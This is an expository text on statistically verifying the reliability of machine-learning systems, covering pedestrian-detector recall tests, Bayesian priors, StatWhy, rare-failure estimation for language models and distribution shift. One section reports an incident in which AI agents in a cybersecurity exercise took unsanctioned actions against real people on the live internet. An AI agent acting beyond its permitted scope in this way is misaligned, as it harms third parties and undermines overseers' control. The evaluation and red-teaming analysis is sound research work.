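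For digital images, two distributions are close in the weak topology if they give nearly the same probabilities to each static formula on some finite list. Moving a tiny amount of probability to a very different image is therefore a small change, unlike under the ∞-Wasserstein distance.

To show that open claims are verifiable, Genin and Kelly construct a test for "the probability exceeds b". It declares the claim true if the frequency among n items is at least b + t_n, where

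t_n = √( ln(π²n² / 6α) / (2n) ).

Hoeffding's bound limits the probability of a false pass at sample size n to 6α/(π²n²). These limits add up to α over all sample sizes, so the tester can check the result after every image and stop at the first pass. Checking this often requires more data. With b = 0.9 and α = 0.05, no detector can pass before 850 images, and the pass mark is 994 out of 1,000 or 9,332 out of 10,000. A detector with a true recall of 0.95 has a better than even chance of passing within about 4,000 images.

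The converse holds because the probability of passing changes continuously with recall, which is also why an indifference region is necessary. Suppose a tester claims to verify "recall is at least 0.9" by requiring at least 90 detections out of 100. A detector with a recall of exactly 0.9 satisfies the claim and passes with probability 0.58, but one with a recall of 0.899 violates it and still passes with probability 0.57. Whatever the pass mark and sample size, a test that often passes the detector at 0.9 also often passes some detector just below it.

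The theorem has these conditions:

- The items are independent draws from one distribution.
- There is a distance between possible items, and countably many basic yes-or-no observations are enough to describe where an item lies.
- The tester can settle each of these observations with probability 1. A measurement that falls exactly on the edge of an interval would cause trouble, because no finite precision shows on which side it lies, so such cases must have probability 0.
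- The tests are feasible in the same sense, so the tester can always tell whether a sample passes.

With finitely many possible images and an oracle that labels each one, only the first condition can fail.

The theorem gives the following results for claims about the detector, if the tester draws only pedestrian images:

| Claim | Can a sample verify it? | Can a sample refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall exceeds 0.9 | yes | no |
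| Recall is at least 0.9 | no | yes |
| Recall is exactly 0.95 | no | yes |
| Recall is strictly between 0.94 and 0.96 | yes | no |
| The detector can miss a pedestrian | yes, by one miss | no |
| The detector never misses a pedestrian | no | yes, by one miss |

The "no" in the first row matters little, because the only violation that no test can establish is a recall of exactly 0.9. If the recall is 0.85, a test can verify that it is below 0.9, which refutes the claim. But no test can verify "never misses" for any detector that satisfies it, because some detectors fail too rarely for the test to reliably tell them from a perfect one. "Exactly 0.95" has the same problem, since a test that accepts this claim 95% of the time when it is true also accepts it almost 95% of the time when the recall is 0.9501.

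If the oracle's label is right, a single miss settles the last two rows with certainty. A sample without misses never proves that the detector is perfect, but a large enough one can support the weaker claim that misses are rare.

If the tester draws from all images instead, the claim in the second row, "recall is at least 0.9", becomes neither verifiable nor refutable. Under Kawamoto's convention, a distribution without pedestrians violates this claim, but no sample can show that there are no pedestrians at all.

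### Three ways to handle the threshold

Since no test can keep both kinds of error small right up to the threshold, the tester has to give something up.

A test can return "undecided" instead of guaranteeing an answer, as with Clopper–Pearson intervals. If the true recall is exactly 0.9, the verdict can stay "undecided" forever, and no better result is available.

A tester who needs an answer can use an indifference region, such as recalls between 0.88 and 0.92. Every detector outside the region has a recall of either at most 0.88 or at least 0.92. Because there is a gap between these two groups, a sample can both verify and refute that such a detector belongs to either one. In exchange, the tester gives up any limit on wrong verdicts about detectors inside the region.

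The third possibility is to drop error limits at particular sample sizes and require only that the verdict eventually be right. Genin and Kelly show that this is possible for a larger class of claims, those where the claim and its negation are both countable unions of closed sets (a closed set is one whose complement is open). All the claims in the table belong to this class. For the recall requirement, the tester can answer "satisfied" if the frequency is at least 0.9 + t_n and "violated" otherwise. If the true recall is exactly 0.9, the plug-in verdict keeps changing forever, whereas this rule's verdict is wrong only finitely often, with probability 1. A similar rule accepts "exactly 0.95" while the frequency is within a shrinking margin of 0.95, and it is eventually right about that claim too.

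Such a verdict is of little use for approving a car, because nobody can tell when the verdict has stopped changing. For a detector with a recall of 0.91, the margin t_n takes about 136,000 images to shrink to 0.01, and until then the detector will usually fail the test.

### What 95% confidence means

For 930 detections out of 1,000, the 95% interval runs from 0.912 to 0.945. The 95% describes the method, in that if many testers each drew a fresh sample and computed an interval, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. The 95% is not the probability that the true recall lies between 0.912 and 0.945, because the recall is a fixed number that is either in that range or not.

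A method can have 95% coverage without every interval it reports being 95% likely to contain the true recall. For example, a method could ignore the images and roll a twenty-sided die, reporting the interval from 0 to 1 on rolls of 1 to 19 and the single value 0.5 on a 20. This method captures the true recall at least 95% of the time, whatever the recall is, but after a roll of 20, nobody should be 95% sure that the recall is exactly 0.5. Clopper–Pearson intervals make sensible use of the data, but the definition of confidence alone doesn't turn their coverage into a probability for a particular interval.

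The p-value of a test can be misread in a similar way. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, the claim the tester hopes to reject, is true. For a recall of exactly 0.9, the probability of 930 or more detections is about 0.0006. Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga (2022), in *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs*, stress that this is a probability in a possible world where the null hypothesis is true, which may not be the real world. It is not the probability that the recall is 0.9. A large p-value does not establish the null hypothesis either. With 93 detections out of 100, the p-value is 0.21, which is no evidence that the detector violates the requirement.

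The share of "satisfied" verdicts that are wrong depends on how many of the tested detectors meet the specification. Suppose a company tests 100 detectors, of which 10 meet it. The test passes a bad detector with probability 0.05 and a good one with probability 0.8 (its power). On average, 8 good detectors and 4.5 bad ones pass, so 36% of the expected passes are wrong, even though the test passes only 5% of bad detectors.

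| Good detectors out of 100 | Expected correct passes | Expected false passes | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 86% |

These figures assume that every bad detector passes 5% of the time. With a limit of 5%, that happens only if they are all close to the threshold, because much worse detectors pass far less often. The company can also retest the detectors that pass on new images. In the middle row, this leaves 6.4 good detectors and about 0.2 bad ones on average, so only 3% of the final passes are wrong. But the company has then rejected more than a third of its good detectors.

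### Putting a probability on the recall

To calculate the probability that this detector meets the specification, the tester needs a prior, a probability distribution over the detector's possible recalls, chosen before the test. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the sample to give a posterior distribution. In the example with 10 good detectors out of 100, the prior probability that a detector is good is 0.1, and after a pass it rises to 8/12.5, or 0.64.

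For an unknown recall, the usual choice is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a simple updating rule, which is to add the number of detections to a and the number of misses to b. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, under which all recalls between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The table compares it with a sceptical prior, Beta(40, 10), centred on a recall of 0.8, and an optimistic one, Beta(95, 5), centred on 0.95. The entries are probabilities that the recall exceeds 0.9:

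| Prior | Before the test | After 93 of 100 | After 930 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.80 | more than 0.999 |
| Beta(40, 10) | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.997 |
| Beta(95, 5) | 0.97 | 0.98 | more than 0.999 |

With 100 images, the prior largely determines the answer. With 1,000, all three testers agree.

Statistical model checkers already offer Bayesian methods. *SReach* (Wang, Zuliani and colleagues, 2014) presents a tool for systems that combine continuous motion with random events. Users can choose Bayesian methods or others, such as Wald's sequential test. The paper's experiments use Bayesian estimation with a uniform prior.

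Frequentists, who define probability by long-run frequency, object that the prior often has no good source. A newly designed detector does not come from a known population of detectors, and two experts may choose different priors. Even the uniform prior isn't neutral, since it gives the requirement a probability of only 0.10 before the test.

A Bayesian verdict has no guaranteed error rate. Suppose the tester passes any detector whose recall exceeds 0.9 with a posterior probability of at least 0.95. With the optimistic prior, 92 detections out of 100 are enough, so a detector with a recall of exactly 0.9 wrongly passes 32% of the time. It would pass even without a test, because the prior probability that its recall exceeds 0.9 is already 0.97. With the uniform prior, the same rule requires 96 detections, and this detector wrongly passes 2.4% of the time.

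The Bayesian can answer that the buyer wants to know whether this particular detector is good, which the frequentist's guarantee doesn't establish. The base-rate example supports this, since a company that knows from experience that one prototype in ten succeeds shouldn't ignore that when reading a test result. A regulator, however, has reason to prefer a limit on false passes that holds whatever the true recall is, because it doesn't depend on the manufacturer's optimism. The manufacturer can still use a prior to decide which prototypes to develop further.

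### The verdict as a disjunction

Kawamoto's original logic can express statistical properties of hypothesis tests, but it cannot describe the procedure of a test or reason about whether the procedure is correct. Belief Hoare logic, which he developed with Sato and Suenaga, can do both. It extends Hoare logic, a standard method of reasoning about programs. The basic statement in Hoare logic has the form

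{precondition} program {postcondition}

and means that if the precondition holds before the program runs, and the program finishes, the postcondition holds afterwards. Here the program performs hypothesis tests, the precondition states what the tests require, and the postcondition states what the tester may believe.

Such a belief is knowledge of a disjunction. Suppose the detector catches 96 of 100 pedestrians, so that the p-value is 0.024. The tester then knows that at least one of these is true:

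- The recall exceeds 0.9.
- The sample was unluckily far from the population, in a way that has a probability of at most 0.024.
- The sample did not meet the test's requirements, for example because the draws were not independent.

In symbols, Kawamoto and colleagues define the belief in a hypothesis φ, from a test A on a dataset y with p-value at most ε, as

K(φ ∨ τ ∨ ¬ϖ),

where τ stands for the unlucky sample and ϖ for the test's requirements. K is the knowledge operator, applied to the whole disjunction, so the tester doesn't know which part is true. The belief in φ can therefore be false, however small the p-value is, unless it is 0.

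The definition also allows worthless beliefs. If a tester knows that all the images came from one drive, the third part of the disjunction is certainly true, and the tester formally "believes" that the recall exceeds 0.9. Kawamoto and colleagues therefore call a test meaningful only if, beforehand, the tester considers it possible that φ is false and the requirements hold. The requirements must also actually hold for the result to mean anything. These prior beliefs cover only what is possible, not how probable it is, so the logic treats a company where half the detectors are good the same as one where a tenth are.

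Kawamoto and colleagues leave the dispute between Bayesians and frequentists outside the logic, and say that users can fill in its rules with tests of either kind. The logic does, however, require a complete record of tests. A tester who runs the same test on two datasets and reports only the smaller p-value can nearly double the chance of a false pass. Because the record contains both tests, the tester can derive a belief only with the sum of the two p-values.

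Two of the rules suit the detector less well. For tests that compare averages, Kawamoto and colleagues allow a one-sided test of "greater than" only if the analyst knows that "less than" is impossible. A similar rule for recall would require the tester to know in advance that recall is not below 0.9, which is much of what the test is meant to establish. Ordinary statistics doesn't require this condition. Among all recalls up to 0.9, the probability of catching at least 96 of 100 pedestrians is highest at exactly 0.9, so the p-value of 0.024 is also an upper bound for lower recalls.

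The rule for conjunctions has a more serious problem. When two tests support two hypotheses, the logic lets the analyst believe both together with the smaller of the two p-values, a rule that Kawamoto and colleagues take from statistics textbooks. Suppose the detector catches 930 of 1,000 pedestrians on sunny days and 7 of 8 on snowy days. The p-values are 0.0006 and 0.81. The rule gives a p-value of at most 0.0006 for "recall exceeds 0.9 in both kinds of weather", although there is almost no evidence about snow. The smaller p-value is evidence only that recall exceeds 0.9 in at least one kind of weather. The larger p-value, 0.81, is safe to report for the conjunction, for the same reason that the limit on false passes for a conjunction is the largest of the individual limits.

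### Checking the requirements with StatWhy

StatWhy automates this kind of reasoning for OCaml programs. The programmer writes the preconditions in a "requires" clause and the conclusion in an "ensures" clause. StatWhy then generates the logical statements that must be true for the conclusion to follow, and passes them to automatic provers.

An example is a t-test of whether a population's average differs from 1.0. In Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga, in *User Documentation for StatWhy v1.4.0*, the "requires" clause contains these conditions:

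- The analyst has not run any earlier tests.
- The data come from a normal distribution.
- The data are on a scale where differences between values are meaningful.
- The analyst considers it possible that the average is below 1.0, and also possible that it is above 1.0.

If the programmer leaves out the condition about the normal distribution, the proof fails and StatWhy displays the statement it could not prove. The programmer then has to consider whether the condition is plausible, or choose another test. The tool also distinguishes tests for paired samples from tests for independent samples, and tests that assume equal variances from those that do not.

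The verifier also detects selective reporting. Kawamoto and colleagues give it a program that runs two t-tests and presents the smaller p-value as the result. The verifier fails to prove this claim, but it can prove the claim that uses the sum of both p-values. The checks are fast enough for everyday use, taking eight to ten seconds for programs that combine two to ten hypotheses.

However, StatWhy also applies the faulty rule for conjunctions. One example program, which the manual presents as correct, compares three groups and reports the smallest of three p-values as the p-value for the claim that all three differ from one another. A programmer who checked the detector's recall in several kinds of weather this way would get a formal proof of an unjustified conclusion.

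Even where its rules are right, StatWhy checks only that the conclusion follows from the stated conditions. It assumes that the functions that calculate the p-values are correct, and it cannot check whether the population is normal. Its record of tests covers only the program itself, so an analyst who tried twenty datasets in another program can still state that there were no earlier tests. Likewise, if the programmer states that the images are independent draws from the true distribution, the tool accepts this even if they are successive frames from a single drive.

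## Specifications that allow no failures, or very few

A recall just above 0.9 means that the detector misses almost one pedestrian in ten, which nobody would accept in a finished car. A stricter requirement might be that the detector "never misses a pedestrian". This could mean any of the following:

- No input fails: the detector reports a pedestrian in every possible image that shows one.
- The failure probability is zero: h ⊃ P_0 ¬ψ is true of the true distribution.
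- The failure probability is below a small bound b, such as one in a million: h ⊃ P_[0, b) ¬ψ is true of the true distribution.

If no input fails, the failure probability is zero, but it can also be zero when some inputs fail. Suppose an image is a single brightness value between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and the detector fails only at exactly 0.5. A failing input exists, but its probability is zero. With digital images, the failing input could be a pattern of coloured noise over a pedestrian. The car's camera would never record this image, but an attacker who can feed images into the computer could still use it.

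A single failure in a random sample refutes both the claim that no input fails and the claim that the failure probability is zero. If the sample contains no failures, it can support only an upper bound on the failure probability. Even a very large sample without failures gives no information about images that the true distribution never produces.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. Then n trials in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p at which such a clean record still has a probability of 5%, we solve

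(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If all n samples pass, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because at any higher probability all n would pass less than 5% of the time. This bound is close to 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is called the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Exact bound | 3/n |
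|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.0295 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.00299 | 0.003 |
| 3,000,000 | just under 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

(The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval has a higher upper end, about 3.7/n, because it reserves half of the permitted error for the lower end.)

To support a miss rate below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million pedestrian images without a miss. Even a detector that meets the requirement will often fail this test. If its true miss rate is one in two million, it passes only 22% of the time.

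To allow one miss, the tester has to choose a sample of 4.74 million images in advance. If the tester instead stops after 3 million images with no misses, but extends the test to 4.74 million if there is one miss, a detector with a miss rate of exactly one in a million passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. In practice, developers would fix the cause of the miss. Strictly speaking, the repaired detector is a new system, so earlier results don't count towards its test.

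A system that fails once in a million uses still fails about 100 times in 100 million uses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At this rate, it would fail about 2,500 times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events too rare to observe in testing will occur noticeably often once the public uses a model.

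The average number of failures is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. With a million queries a day and a failure probability of one in a million per query, the average is one failure a day, but the probability of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and equates the two.

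If a deployment must have no failures, the test has to be much larger than the deployment. For a deployment of N uses to have at least a 95% chance of no failures, the failure probability per use must be at most about 0.051/N. Supporting that bound at 95% confidence takes about 58·N trials with no failures.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers of critical software faced this limit long before machine learning was common. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common target for critical aircraft functions is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000.

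Some engineers hoped to avoid so much testing by having separate teams write several programs for the same task. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in 10 billion. But programs written by different people tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli argued that establishing how often the programs fail together would take an equally infeasible amount of testing.

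Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose the tester initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, and the program then runs for t hours without failing. The probability that it survives another s hours is

t / (t + s).

When s = t, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of running a second year without failure.

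Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND did the calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

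Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. At the human rate, one would expect 1.4 deaths over that distance, and the probability of none would be 0.25, so even zero deaths would have been weak evidence of a lower death rate. There has been at least one death if every fatal crash involving a Waymo counts. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. Counting one death raises the required distance from 275 to 435 million miles.

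Injuries are much more common than deaths, so testers can learn about them sooner. RAND's corresponding figure for injuries is 3.9 million miles, which Waymo passed long ago. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars have about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. This comparison is much better evidence than the record on deaths, but its strength depends on how well the human crash data match Waymo's routes and reporting.

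### Sampling where failures are common

A tester who cannot run millions of trials needs additional information. Importance sampling uses knowledge of where failures are likely. The tester draws items from another distribution q, in which failures are more common than in the true distribution w, and corrects for this by weighting each failure. With k draws s₁, …, s_k, the estimate of the failure probability is

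(1/k) · the sum of w[s_i]/q[s_i] over all draws s_i that fail.

Suppose rainy nights make up one in 1,000 pedestrian images, and the detector misses 1% of the pedestrians in them but none elsewhere. Its true miss rate is then one in 100,000. If the tester draws 10,000 images, half from rainy nights, the sample contains about 50 misses. Each miss has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000, with a typical error of about 14%. Plain sampling would need about 5 million images for the same precision.

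The tester must know the ratio w/q, which here requires knowing how common rainy nights are, and q must give some probability to every kind of failure. If the detector also fails in fog and the tester draws no foggy images, the estimate will be too low, and the tester will be unable to tell from the sample. Drawing half of the images from all other conditions only partly helps. A single miss among them would have a weight of about 2 and make the estimate roughly twenty times as large.

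The ratio is easier to obtain for a language model, because a program can compute the probability of each answer. Angell and colleagues estimate how likely a model is to answer a given prompt harmfully, which can be rare. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable next piece of text. When it instead generated 10,000 answers to each request by random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

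Angell and colleagues take the distribution q from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Reweighting the copy's answers gives estimates that match those from 10,000 ordinary answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples are enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The comparison leaves out prompts for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't show whether the method is accurate for much rarer events, although some of the method's estimates are as low as five in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a second model, which can make mistakes, to judge the answers.

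*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to the inputs. On mathematical word problems whose details can vary, it finds that models fail disproportionately often on a small set of inputs, and its method learns to draw from these. It reports a relative standard error of about 1% for models with error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million problems to be this precise at an error rate of 0.01%.

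### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score that measures how close an item is to failing, such as how doubtful the detector is about a pedestrian. For rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where an item fails if it reaches L_K,

P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) · P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) · … · P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_(K−1)).

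The bar means "given that". In a typical version, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 items and set L₁ so that the 100 with the highest scores reach it.
2. Discard the others and fill up the set with randomly changed copies of these 100, rejecting changes that bring an item below L₁. The changes must follow the true distribution restricted to items above L₁.
3. Set L₂ so that again 100 of the 1,000 items reach it, and continue until items begin to fail.

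If a tenth of the items pass each of six levels, the failure probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million, and the tester has used about 6,000 items. If the items at each level were independent, the typical error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need about 18.5 million items to match that error. The real error is larger because the changed copies resemble their originals. Splitting also requires a distribution with known probabilities, so it suits simulators better than photographs from real roads.

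Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, test splitting on language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event is that the model's first choice is a particular word piece, which has a probability between 10^−9 and 10^−5. They make the random changes to the model's internal activations instead of to the text, using a distribution fitted to real activations. The estimates are less biased than those from the best earlier method, which were often too high, but they vary more from one word piece to another. Importance sampling over input texts often found no text that triggered the event, so it returned an estimate of zero.

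Fitting a distribution adds an assumption, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates to errors in the distribution's tails. The true values are also uncertain because they are estimated from 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, and an event of probability 10^−9 occurs only about four times among them.

Splitting can also work when the tester can only send prompts to a model and read the answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate the probability of rare answers that are excessively long or repetitive, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts are artificial, generated by a program from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the estimate as a frequency in actual use.

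Liu and colleagues split answers while the model is still generating them. At intervals, their program groups the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to fail. It then copies answers in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that end in failure. They prove that this estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups, so bad grouping only makes it less precise.

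For one prompt, 1,048,576 ordinary answers gave a reference failure probability of 1.24 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues then ran their method and the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues 40 times each, with 14,336 answers per run. The average estimates from three versions of their method differed from the reference by 1% to 4%, and the importance sampling average differed by 35%. But the reference is based on only 13 failures, and its 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000 includes all four averages, so this test does not show which method is more accurate.

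The spread between runs is more informative. The most precise of these versions has a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the probability itself. Plain sampling would still need 2.16 times as many answers to match that precision, and importance sampling was less precise than plain sampling here. For another prompt, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of failure and reused the old samples. Importance sampling's estimate for the broadest definition was 58% too low, because the altered model rarely produced the newly included failures. The errors of their own method were between 1% and 14%.

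### Extrapolating from near failures

Another approach is to measure how close the tested items came to failing and extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this using each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows a certain behaviour. A tester measures this for, say, 1,000 prompts and forecasts the highest value among 100,000.

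The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability, has a Gumbel-type tail. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor, which is less than one. For example, suppose the highest probability is about 10^−8 among 100 prompts and 10^−6 among 1,000. The exponent is now 0.75 times what it was, so the forecast is 10^−4.5 for 10,000 prompts and 10^−3.4, or about one in 2,400, for 100,000.

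In tests on requests for dangerous information, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

These forecasts assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the ten highest test values already show the shape of the tail. Suppose the model behaves quite differently on a kind of prompt that makes up one in 50,000. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of including none of this kind, in which case the extrapolation cannot account for them. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to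 a billion real ones means extrapolating over six.

Angell and colleagues tried a similar forecast with better estimates for each prompt. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to reliably predict the highest risk among the other 70%. But they extrapolated to only 2.3 times as many prompts, so their result is weak evidence about how well long extrapolations work.

### Adding prior evidence

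Engineers may have other reasons to trust a system, such as a proof about one part of it or the record of an earlier version. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others developed, takes these reasons into account without requiring a complete prior distribution. An assessor might state only that, with probability 0.9, the failure probability is at most one in ten million. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement.

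If the claim to be supported is "at most one in a million", the least favourable prior puts probability 0.9 on exactly one in ten million and 0.1 on a value just above one in a million. After n clean trials, the claim is true with a probability of at least

0.9·(1 − 10^−7)^n / [0.9·(1 − 10^−7)^n + 0.1·(1 − 10^−6)^n].

This reaches 0.95 after about 830,000 clean trials, compared with the 3 million required by the rule of three. If the assessor's initial confidence is only 0.5, it takes almost 3.3 million, which is more than the rule of three requires.

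The saving is valid only if the assessor's confidence is justified, and the shorter test is unlikely to reveal that it isn't. A system that fails slightly more often than once in a million trials has about a 44% chance of completing 830,000 trials without a failure. The method's accuracy is also hard to measure at such low failure rates, because checking it would require the trials it is meant to save. The method seems most useful when the prior evidence is a long record from a very similar system.

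### Random tests and deliberate search

A tester who wants to refute "no input fails" does not need to sample at random. If the failure rate is one in a million, it takes a million random images on average to see one miss. A search program that repeatedly changes an image to make the detector less certain may find a miss much sooner. People who test language models call deliberate search for failures red teaming.

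The share of search attempts that find a failure depends on the search method as much as on the system, so it is not a failure rate. If 300 of 1,000 attempts find a failure, a better method would give a figure higher than 30%. Eshra and colleagues likewise note that red teaming shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable those failures are under an independently chosen distribution. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none, since it may not have tried the inputs that cause them. When a search does find failures, they can help a later estimate by showing where importance sampling should draw more items.

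A low failure rate on images drawn from the true distribution gives little protection against an attacker, who can choose which images to use. If the detector fails on one image in a billion, ordinary driving will rarely produce such an image, but an attacker who knows of one can use it every time.

Small changes in the input can make failure much more likely, even without an adversary. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand under the worst rewording. The lower estimate is too small to check by ordinary sampling, but they found shifts of several orders of magnitude for many requests.

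Baluta and colleagues discuss the same contrast for images near a given one. An attacker wants the smallest change that causes an error, whereas random testing measures adversarial density, the share of nearby images that cause one. The size of the smallest change and the density can rank detectors differently. One detector may resist all small changes but fail on most larger ones, while another has a single weak spot very close to the original image. The second is easier to attack but makes fewer errors under random noise. Baluta and colleagues argue that density is still useful, partly because some defences take a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, which makes a single weak spot harmless.

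### Ten runs out of 122

A recent incident shows how differently the same data bear on a claim that failures never happen and a claim about how often they happen. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced AI models can do. According to its *Incident Report* of August 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times, using seven models as agents that worked through many steps on their own. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

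These runs refute the claim that such agents never act outside the permitted scope under the test's conditions. One run would have been enough, and the conclusion does not depend on how AISI chose the models or whether the runs were independent.

The failure rate is much less clear. Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, but this figure pools all seven models. Two of the actions came from one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which leaves nine runs for that model. The last column shows the 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals that would apply if the runs were independent:

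| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The pooled 8.2% is not an estimate for any one model, and it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used material that earlier agents had left behind, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope.

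The conditions also differed from ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse in cyberattacks. It says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Even if all 122 runs had been independent runs of one model, and none had produced an incident, the tester could have claimed with 95% confidence only that the model's incident rate under those conditions was at most 2.4%.

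## When the test data are not independent draws from the true distribution

The runs in AISI's exercise were not independent, and test data can depart from the ideal in other ways too. The guarantees for the pedestrian detector require all of the following:

- The test images come from the true distribution.
- No draw affects another.
- Nobody chose or trained the detector with the help of the test images.
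- The oracle's labels are correct.
- The system behaves in the test as it does in use.

If one of these conditions fails, collecting more data in the same way narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats a large enough sample as only one of three conditions for a safety evaluation. The other two are that the test inputs represent those in deployment and that a good result extends beyond the inputs tested.

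### Sampling from the wrong distribution

Suppose the tester's pedestrian images come from a distribution v, but the cars will meet pedestrian images from a distribution w. Let R be the set of images in which the detector reports a pedestrian, so that its recall is v[R] in the test and w[R] in use. The two recalls differ by at most the total variation distance D(v, w), because that is the largest such difference over all sets:

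|v[R] − w[R]| ≤ D(v, w).

The same argument works for any static formula. At a distance of 0.1, a recall of 0.93 in the test may fall to 0.83 in use. This happens if w moves a tenth of the probability from images the detector catches to images it misses.

At this distance, no test result can establish that recall exceeds 0.9, because even a detector that catches every pedestrian under v may have a recall of exactly 0.9 under w.

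The distance must also be measured between the two distributions of pedestrian images. Suppose pedestrians appear in a fifth of all images, and the two distributions over all images are 0.1 apart. The whole difference may be among the pedestrian images, so recall could fall by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, from 0.93 to 0.43.

Testers seldom know the distance, and they can't measure it by comparing two samples of photographs, which have practically no image in common. However, a tester may know what differs between the test and the place of use. Suppose the 1,000 test images divide as follows:

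| Road | Pedestrian images | Detections | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 800 | 784 | 0.98 |
| Wet | 200 | 146 | 0.73 |
| All | 1,000 | 930 | 0.93 |

If half of the pedestrian images in the city where the cars will drive show wet roads, the estimated recall there is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.855, and the detector fails. The distance between the distributions is at least 0.3, so the general bound allows any recall down to 0.63. Reweighting gives a much more precise answer, but it assumes the detector does equally well on wet roads in both cities. It also doubles the typical error, from 0.008 to 0.016, because half of the estimate depends on 200 images.

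In *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) call the assumption that data are identically distributed "always invalid to some degree". They mean that the data a system receives in operation rarely match its training data. Test data usually come from the same source as training data, so they rarely match the operational data either. Some systems also continue to learn after release, so the system in use is no longer the one that passed the test.

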